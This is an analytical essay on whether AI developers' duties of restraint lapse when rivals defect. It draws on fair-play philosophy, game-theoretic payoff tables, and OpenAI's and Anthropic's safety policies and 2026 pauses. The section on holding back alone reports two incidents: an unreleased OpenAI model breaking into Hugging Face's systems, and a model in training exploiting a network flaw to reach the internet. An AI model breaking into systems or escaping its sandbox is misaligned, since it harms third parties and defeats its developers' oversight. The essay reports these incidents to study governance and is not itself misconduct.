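# Fair play, reciprocity and whether AI developers' duties of restraint lapse when rivals free-ride

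## What does it mean for a duty of restraint to depend on rivals?

AI developers sometimes delay training a model, keep a finished one off the market, or spend months on safeguards because they judge that going faster would put people in danger. Restraint, in this sense, is a limit that a developer places on its own AI work for the sake of safety, sacrificing revenue, staff time and competitive position. A competitor that accepts no such limit can gain the revenue and position that the careful company gives up. Anyone who thinks developers have a duty of restraint therefore has to say whether it is a conditional obligation, meaning one that binds only if some condition holds, in this case that rivals hold back too. Some AI companies have written an answer into their safety policies. Philosophers have argued about the general question since at least the seventeenth century, mostly in connection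 with civil peace and obedience to the state.

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model whose biological capabilities worry the company's own staff. They agree that neither will sell its model until an outside laboratory has tried for eight weeks, and failed, to get it to produce instructions for making a pathogen. After three weeks, Birch starts selling its model anyway. Alder has five weeks of testing left and is starting to lose customers. Birch's move could affect Alder's duty in five ways.

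| Effect on Alder's duty | What Alder owes this week | What Alder owes if Birch withdraws its model and resumes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | Nothing; it may sell | Nothing, unless the two make a new agreement |
| Suspension | Nothing for the time being | The full test again |
| Reduction | Less of the same, say two more weeks on the worst dangers | Probably the full test again |
| Change of content | Something else, such as warning a regulator or helping Birch to add safeguards | It depends on what made the change necessary |
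| No effect | The remaining five weeks | The remaining five weeks |

Alder may sell its model in the week of Birch's breach whether the breach ends Alder's duty or only suspends it. If Birch later returns to the test, Alder has to take its model off the market again if its duty was only suspended, but not if the duty has ended. The ending of a duty is usually called release, a word companies also use for making a model available, but the context nearly always makes clear which is meant.

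Changing what a duty requires is also different from reducing it. A reduced duty is by definition less demanding than the original, but a changed one may demand just as much of Alder, or more. Suppose the point of waiting was to keep pathogen instructions out of circulation. Once Birch's model is supplying them, another five weeks of waiting by Alder may protect few people, while the same money spent on outbreak detection might protect many. Someone who holds that Alder should now pay for outbreak detection still thinks Alder has a duty, though a different one.

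### Where the duty comes from

There are at least four possible reasons why Alder had to wait, and the reason determines which of the five effects follows.

Alder may have promised to show restraint. If it exchanged promises with Birch, each company gave its word in return for the other's, so it is natural to think that Birch's breach affects Alder's obligation. It would be much odder to think so if Alder had made its promise to the public without mentioning Birch.

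Another reason for restraint is fairness to the companies that are restraining themselves. It seems natural for this duty to depend on rivals too, since a company that gives nothing up has made no sacrifice for Alder to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes the two standard statements of the idea. H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, described it in 1955 as a right held by people who have kept the rules of a joint enterprise. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, named it the principle of fairness in 1971 and limited it to just institutions whose benefits people have voluntarily accepted.

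Alder might also have a reason to hold back based on mutual advantage, if every developer would be better off under general restraint than in a free-for-all. This reason naturally depends on what rivals do, because a company that holds back alone may lose the gain that was its reason for holding back. Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) is the classic source on what people owe one another when no power exists to make the others comply. David Gauthier, a twentieth-century Canadian philosopher, argued that it is rational to cooperate with people one expects to cooperate.

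Finally, Alder may have a duty not to endanger people. It seems odd for this duty to depend on Birch's conduct, because a stranger whom Alder's model might help to kill made no bargain with either company, and Birch's breach did not make Alder's model any safer for her. Birch's conduct can still matter as a fact about the circumstances, since it may change how much danger Alder's model adds to what is already there, but it gives Alder no grievance against the stranger.

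All four reasons can apply to Alder at once, and they can lead to different answers. Birch's breach could end what Alder owes Birch under their agreement without changing what Alder owes everyone else. An argument that "the duty" lapses when a rival abandons restraint is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which duty.

### Defectors and free-riders

Birch has defected. Defection means not practising a restraint that others practise or have agreed to, whatever the reason. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, use the word a little more broadly in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In their usage, a company defects when it fails to maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which includes being willing to delay a model until there is evidence that it is safe. They add that a company may defect unintentionally, because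 it did not foresee the effects of investing too little in safety, and that when an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it.

Free-riding is a narrower and more serious charge. To free-ride is to benefit from others' restraint while refusing to bear a fair share of the burden. In *Moral Free Riding*, Cullity (1995) takes as his model a passenger who rides without buying a ticket on a bus system that runs on trust. Economists and game theorists also use the term, but without implying blame. Cullity notes that a free ride by their definitions need not be unfair, because it can be taken on an objectionable scheme, such as a cartel. A developer that complains about its rivals' free-riding is using the term in the moral sense.

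A defector need not be a free-rider in that sense. Suppose Birch misread an interim report from the laboratory and believed that its model had passed. Birch carelessly broke the agreement, but it did not refuse to bear its share of the cost. Or suppose Birch is a small firm that would go bankrupt after eight weeks without sales, while Alder could cover the cost of the same delay from its marketing budget. Birch then refused a share of the cost, but whether that share was fair is open to dispute. If it was unfair, Birch was not free-riding, even though it broke the agreement.

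Both companies might also start selling on the same morning. Both would then have broken their word, but neither would be free-riding, because neither would be taking advantage of the other's restraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding, the complaint against a free-rider is that he claims an exemption while relying on others not to claim it. If everybody claims it, nobody can make that complaint. The entry draws the uncomfortable conclusion that it seems at least possible in theory for a whole group to bring about a catastrophe for itself without any member having wronged another.

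The same entry expresses doubt that real disasters often fit this description, and AI fits it badly. The people at risk from Alder's and Birch's models are mostly not AI developers and had no restraint to offer or withhold. If the two companies are equally reckless, they may have no complaint against each other, while everyone else still has a good one. The public's complaint could rest on the duty not to endanger people, but not on fairness among developers.

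### Why others can ride at all

A bus company can use a conductor to stop people from riding without paying, but Alder cannot stop others from benefiting from its waiting. The waiting produces what economists call a public good, one that is both non-excludable and non-rivalrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates these terms with examples. A streetlight is non-excludable because if Bob pays for it, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. Rice is rivalrous because Sally cannot eat a grain that Bob has eaten. A symphony is non-rivalrous because her enjoyment of it takes nothing away from his.

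A lower risk of catastrophe is the same kind of good as the streetlight and the symphony. If Alder's delay makes it less likely that somebody uses a model to start a pandemic, Birch's staff and shareholders are safer too. Alder cannot limit the protection to those who waited, and protecting Birch's employees leaves no less protection for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares this good with a stable climate and a low risk of world-scale war. It argues that the developer pays for safety measures while the benefits spread to everyone, so companies and states are all tempted to invest too little and rely on the rest. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) applies the same reasoning to extinction risk in general, with advanced AI as its first case study.

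Not all AI safety is a public good, though. Customers will pay more for a reliable product, and Askell and colleagues count this among the market incentives for care, along with reputation and the fear of lawsuits. A developer whose model gives a hospital fewer wrong dosages recovers some of its safety costs from the hospital. These incentives weaken where the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, or would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Catastrophic risk has both features, so preventing it is the part of safety where free-riding is a serious worry.

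Restraint also differs from the usual examples in what counts as a contribution. Taxpayers contribute to a streetlight by paying for it, while Alder contributes by not doing something, as a factory does when it stops discharging waste into a lake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these constraint cases, as opposed to cases of pooling resources. Contributions of this kind can be hard to see, because a rival that has no model ready to sell looks, from outside, much like one that is holding a model back.

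The number of parties also matters. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each can see that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, whereas a thousand people would each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The leading AI developers are few, and in that respect they are closer to Hume's two neighbours. Any one of them can make a large difference to the total risk and can expect the others to notice what it does.

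### Two games

Two of game theory's standard models for situations like Alder's often come up in arguments about AI. Each can be shown in a small table of payoffs, where a higher number means an outcome the company prefers.

For the *prisoner's dilemma*, suppose that each company that waits reduces risk by an amount worth 2 to Alder and 2 to Birch, but loses 3 by waiting. If both wait, each gains 4 in safety and loses 3, for a payoff of 1. If only Birch waits, Alder gains 2 without losing anything, and Birch gains 2 but loses 3, for a payoff of −1. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

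| | Birch waits | Birch sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alder sells** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Alder does better by selling whatever Birch does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if Birch waits, and 0 instead of −1 if Birch sells. Birch is in the same position. So if both companies are self-interested, both sell and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had waited. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to testify against each other.

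One unpaid fare leaves the other passengers about where they were, but when Birch alone sells, Alder ends up at −1 in the table, below the 0 it would have had if nobody had ever tried to hold back. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls someone who profits in this way at the cooperators' expense a "foul-dealer", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). His example is the one party that keeps its weapons when everyone else disarms. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, every lone defector is a foul-dealer.

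This can change with more companies. Add a third, Cedar, and keep the same figures. If all three wait, each gets 3. If Birch sells while Alder and Cedar wait, those two each get 4 in safety and lose 3 by waiting, which leaves them with 1, compared with 0 if all three sell. Birch gets 4 and is now an ordinary free-rider: it reduces the others' gains without wiping them out. Alder and Cedar would each still gain by selling too. But the arrangement is still worth having for them, which counts against the view that a single defection destroys the point of restraint. These figures assume that a company loses the same amount by waiting whatever its rivals do. If Birch uses its head start to take the others' customers, Alder and Cedar lose more and may be back below zero.

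In the *assurance game*, the best outcome for each company is for both to wait. Game theorists also call it the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau: two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma gives typical payoffs, which carry over to the two companies like this:

| | Birch waits | Birch sells |
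|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder sells** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Developers would be in this position if each thought untested models so dangerous that it would rather both companies waited than have the market to itself. Alder would then fear waiting alone, which would leave it with nothing, but it would have no wish to exploit Birch's patience.

The main difference between the two games is that trust can make waiting rational only in the assurance game. Askell and colleagues treat cooperation as rational when its expected payoff, given how likely the other side is to cooperate, exceeds that of defecting. Let *p* be the probability that Birch waits. In the assurance game, waiting is worth 4*p* to Alder and selling is worth 3 regardless, so Alder should wait if it is more than 75 per cent confident that Birch will. Assurance, meaning good grounds for believing that Birch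 will do its part, can therefore change Alder's decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, waiting is worth 2*p* − 1 and selling is worth 2*p*. Selling is worth 1 more at every value of *p*, even if Alder is certain that Birch will wait.

Payoffs describe what companies want, which doesn't settle their duties, since a company can have a duty to do what it does not want to do. But payoffs do help us judge how far to believe a developer that blames its rivals. If Alder is in an assurance game and says it sold only because Birch did, the excuse fits its interests, because Alder would have preferred to wait if Birch had waited too. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder would have gained by selling even if Birch had kept its word, so Birch's breach may be just a convenient excuse.

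## What have AI developers said and done about restraint when rivals do not match it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety policies that make allowances for careless rivals, but with opposite defaults. OpenAI's policy requires it to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has gone without them. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has committed it to delaying its most capable models only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals or that they are careful too. In the second half of 2026, though, both companies held back work for weeks at a time without making that restraint conditional on what others did.

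### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development.

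The exception appears under the heading "Marginal risk", which means the risk that an action adds to what would exist anyway. It applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much good its own safeguards could do. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

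1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back up that claim.

This is a reduction, one of the five ways Birch's breach could affect Alder's duty. OpenAI would still owe safeguards, though possibly weaker ones. If every developer followed the fourth condition, all of their safeguards could fall nearly to the level of the most careless developer's, though not below it. A developer whose rival has almost no safeguards can be more protective than that rival by doing very little. Protection then depends mostly on the second condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

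Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI's same-day announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), summarizes the clause slightly more narrowly than it is written. The summary mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the clause also covers one that has developed such a system without releasing it.

Rivals' conduct also affects OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Before a release, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the planned safeguards are good enough. Among other things, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this step, so a rival's carelessness could influence what the panel accepts as good enough without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard.

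The clause seems to have remained in place until at least September 2026. In May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement as the policy the company was applying.

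### Anthropic's change of default

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The second version, published in October 2024, kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the earlier commitment as one the company made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

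The old policy was a little less strict than that description suggests. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards imminent catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version went further. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. So an exception for careless rivals existed before 2026, but until Anthropic invoked it, the company had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

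Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that default. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, and in particular feared that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone. It now keeps one list of plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and another of recommendations for the whole industry, which it hopes to promote but says it cannot commit to following on its own.

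The gap between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the whole industry depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections and expects to meet the industry recommendation too. The gap is wider for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such models make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Its own plan is to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the strong argument, and its plan would not then require it to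 stop.

### When Anthropic still has to wait

An appendix to the policy describes three competitive scenarios in which Anthropic takes on a further commitment. Two apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The table follows version 3.1 of the policy, in effect from 2 April 2026.

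| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will | Delaying development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Delaying until its own overall risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
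| General upleveling | A competitor has adopted a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Making a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's commitment as a leader applies whether or not rivals hold back, and depends only on how far behind they are. It ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic then has to match the competitors that have caught up before going ahead, but only if all of them can show that they have contained the risk.

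Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors, Birch and Cedar, all have highly capable models. Birch has excellent safeguards and Cedar has hardly any. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. If Cedar also had strong measures, Anthropic would have to wait until it was as safe as Birch. Anthropic would still have to try to copy any of Birch's measures that it could adopt easily.

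*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, objects to an earlier pledge by the company on similar grounds. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. The post calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival never will. The objection has force against any commitment that needs unanimity, but it does not apply to the commitment covering the case where Anthropic leads, which could bind the company even if all its rivals were reckless, provided they were far enough behind.

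Other situations also fall outside the commitments to delay. For example, a model that could help an expert team make a novel biological weapon does not count as highly capable unless it also meets the test about AI research. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then have to use its judgement.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that the commitments do not stop it from taking cautionary action elsewhere, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they do not cover. Its list of changes describes the revisions as mostly clarifications. The addition suggests that the appendix is not a complete list of when Anthropic would pause. But Anthropic could keep this commitment by considering a pause and deciding against it.

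If Anthropic goes ahead in a dangerous field partly because others are adding to the danger anyway, it must publish a risk report in which it compares its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explains how the comparison affected its decision, and describes what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must both explicitly approve the report. In terms of the Alder and Birch example, the duty has changed from waiting to explaining and campaigning.

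The two companies' policies differ most clearly when they do not know what a rival is doing. Suppose a rival has a Critical model and keeps its safeguards secret. OpenAI cannot rigorously confirm that the safeguards are inadequate, so its own requirements still apply. Anthropic, if it has no clear lead, has made no commitment to wait, because it cannot get strong evidence that the safeguards are adequate. Such cases are likely to be common because restraint is hard to see from outside, and each company's default will then determine whether its policy requires restraint.

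The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between measuring risk against a fixed historical baseline and measuring how much risk a model adds to that from all other models. It observes that a fixed baseline gives consistency but could disadvantage a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safety measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, called for halting development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model that only duplicated a danger already available elsewhere would not require a halt.

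### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Journalists treated version 3.0 as a retreat. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down, and the publication Transformer titled its article "The end of voluntary pauses". It is less clear whether the company also broke a promise.

The case against Anthropic is that a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and competition is a large part of what makes it hard. Anthropic says its commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. It then withdrew the commitment because of what they might do, and it admits that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anyone who had joined the company, bought from it or trusted it because of the commitment could complain that Anthropic dropped it before it was tested.

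In its defence, Anthropic had not presented the policy as permanent, and it says it always intended a "living document". Its board must approve any change after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. In the 2024 footnote, Anthropic had also warned that it might lower its safeguards because of a rival's conduct. Changing a policy is also different from violating it. To show a violation, a critic would need to identify a model that Anthropic trained or released when the version then in force required it to stop.

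These arguments partly address different questions. Anthropic followed its own procedure, which shows that it was entitled to amend the policy, but not that the amendment wronged nobody. A shop that reserves the right to change its returns policy may do so for next week's customers, but last week's customers still have a claim under the old terms. Anthropic's change applied to models it had yet to build, which counts in its favour, but some people had already relied on the old terms. The defence is therefore good against a charge of bad faith, but weaker against the charge that the commitment had offered the public more assurance than a freely amendable policy could give.

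Rivals' behaviour alone cannot release Anthropic from its commitment, because the company made that commitment to the public and not in exchange for a competitor's promise.

### Holding back alone

Most of the restraint that companies practised in 2026 had little to do with these clauses. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a different model it was preparing to release. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

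Later that month OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to research. New monitoring alone added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

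OpenAI explained the August pause by the break-in and by what Astra might be able to do, and did not cite rivals as a reason. Its framework also calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so work on Astra was close to the point where the policy would have required OpenAI to stop anyway.

In a further incident on 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was describing this as pacing its development, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI also gave the example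 of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing AI in an essay of 12 September. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to the first proposal voluntarily and alone. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that same month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed on the need for pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", but ANI's report does not mention any promise by him to slow down.

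OpenAI followed through to some extent, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the start of the scheme on 16 November. This is slight evidence for what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and competition pushes the others to copy it. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. But a company gives up much less by letting in evaluators than by stopping a training run, so OpenAI's willingness to let them in is weak evidence of whether rivals would match a decision to stop training.

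On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to an NDTV Profit report that month. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the signatories can cite it if one of them falls short, but they cannot use it to force that company to comply.

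Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would not begin pretraining its next model until January. It had planned to begin in November, so the delay was at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it, and to make the model behave as intended more reliably. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

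Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also began to test a rule that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

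Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. Anthropic's trial is less than a quarter as long as the 60-day minimum. He calls the trial a first step, and a new procedure may need to start small. Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of how much restraint the company will undertake alone and how much it thinks should wait until its rivals are bound too.

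Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that AI can be built safely, and says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This statement includes no exception for rivals, so it is stricter than the company's formal policy. However, it appears in a personal essay, and it applies only if Anthropic's leaders stop believing that AI can be built safely.

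In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain how he would discover that he was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The answer would show whether rivals are Amodei's real reason for carrying on, because if he opposed a pause that everyone joined, he would have to have another reason.

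OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's essay. The company said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers met comparable standards. It asked for shared standards so that careful developers would not fall behind. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI invited other developers to make the same commitment but did not make its own commitment conditional on theirs.

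### What rivals did in the meantime

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop training. On 5 November, during the weeks that Anthropic later gave up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers received it, so the release also involved some restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article on a site that republishes other outlets' work, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

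Anthropic also kept selling some models while it delayed others. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It had put the general release of some newer models on hold until it could detect misuse better. Earlier in the year, it had withheld its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this delay had probably used up a good part of a several-month lead.

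These releases do not show that anybody was free-riding on Anthropic or OpenAI. No rival had agreed to delay a training run, and a company can sell a finished model while it postpones the next one, as Anthropic did. Google could also have put off a training run that autumn without its customers noticing. It is also hard to establish how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that is a judgement about the race rather than a measured loss.

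Some of this restraint also served the companies' own interests. After one of its models attacked another company, OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to secure its systems before training more. Anthropic's work to secure its model weights protects the public from thieves who might misuse them, but also protects the company's most valuable property. The 2026 pauses show that developers will accept some competitive disadvantage without waiting for others. They are weaker evidence that a developer would do so if nearly all the benefit went to outsiders.

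Outsiders also have to take much of the account on trust. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The blogger still believes the company did move something, because its share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A prospectus is better evidence than an essay, but it discloses a delay only after the company has decided on it, so OpenAI could not have used it in September to learn whether Anthropic was about to hold back as well.

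## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, it did not know whether Anthropic would hold back too. If OpenAI would have raced ahead on learning that Anthropic was holding back, the two companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and better information would not have helped. If it would have been glad to wait too, they were in an assurance game, and a lack of information may have been the main obstacle to a longer joint delay.

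### How much assurance restraint needs

In the assurance game described earlier, a company that sold early got the same payoff whatever its rival did. More realistically, a company does worse when both race than when it races alone, because two reckless companies are more dangerous than one and neither has the market to itself. The table gives Alder's payoffs in such a game, and Birch's are the same with the roles reversed.

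| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Alder races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* again be the probability that Birch holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to Alder, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, or when *p* is greater than two thirds. If Alder is only 60 per cent confident that Birch will hold back, it expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. It will race, even though it would much rather that both companies held back.

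Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's 2019 paper on cooperation lists five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in this example. High trust means a larger *p*. Shared upside raises the 4 that each company gets from joint restraint, and shared downside lowers the 2 from joint racing. Low exposure raises the 0 for holding back alone, and low advantage lowers the 3 for racing against a restrained rival. Changing any one of these four payoffs by one point in that direction reduces the confidence Alder needs from two thirds to one half. A government that bought only from developers who had completed the eight-week test could therefore make restraint rational without increasing trust between the companies.

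If racing while Birch holds back is worth 5 to Alder instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and Alder does better by racing even if it fully trusts Birch to hold back.

The economist Amartya Sen drew this distinction in a 1967 article on saving for future generations. In the isolation problem, as he called it, each person would break the arrangement even if sure that everyone else would keep it, so the group needs compulsion. In the assurance problem, each person will keep the arrangement if confident that the others will too. Rawls took up the distinction in *A Theory of Justice*. He thought that even willing contributors may want to know that others are contributing, and that a public power to enforce the rules can give them this confidence.

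An assurance game naturally suits a duty to hold back if one has good grounds to think that others will. Once Alder has those grounds, it already prefers to do what the duty requires. The same duty can exist in a prisoner's dilemma, but there Alder has to give up a gain to fulfil it, even when it knows that Birch is holding back. Alder might still hold back out of fairness or because it gave its word.

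Because the payoffs represent everything a company cares about, not only money, two companies with identical finances can be in different games. If Alder's directors dislike endangering people, or taking advantage of a rival that has kept its word, racing alone might be worth 3 to them instead of 5. A developer's own values therefore partly determine which game it is in, so it cannot simply cite the prisoner's dilemma as an external fact that excuses it.

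### When the danger changes the game

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) with the first formal model of an AI race. In that model, competitors gain speed by skimping on safety. They are most tempted to do so when they are almost level, and disaster becomes more likely when they know too much about each other's progress. The model also assumes that the harm from losing control of the AI never exceeds the value of winning, which is a large assumption, since losing control might kill everyone, including the winner.

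Roussel and colleagues drop it. They model two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. If a state wins after racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and ask how large the harm from a catastrophe must be, on that scale, before pausing is in a state's self-interest.

If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, the formulas in the appendix give two thresholds. When both states put the harm from a catastrophe below about 1.6, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone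 can build superintelligence lowers both thresholds, because racing is then less likely to decide the winner.

An unequal race can produce a fourth result, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. On the same formulas, it occurs when one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time if both act alike, and both put the harm from a catastrophe at 2. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard always races, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. Further promises from the leader would not help, because the laggard already expects it to pause.

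The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it allows each state only one decision. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. These are decent evidence of growing alarm but weak evidence that any government has passed a particular threshold, because none of them measures how much a government would give up to avoid the risk.

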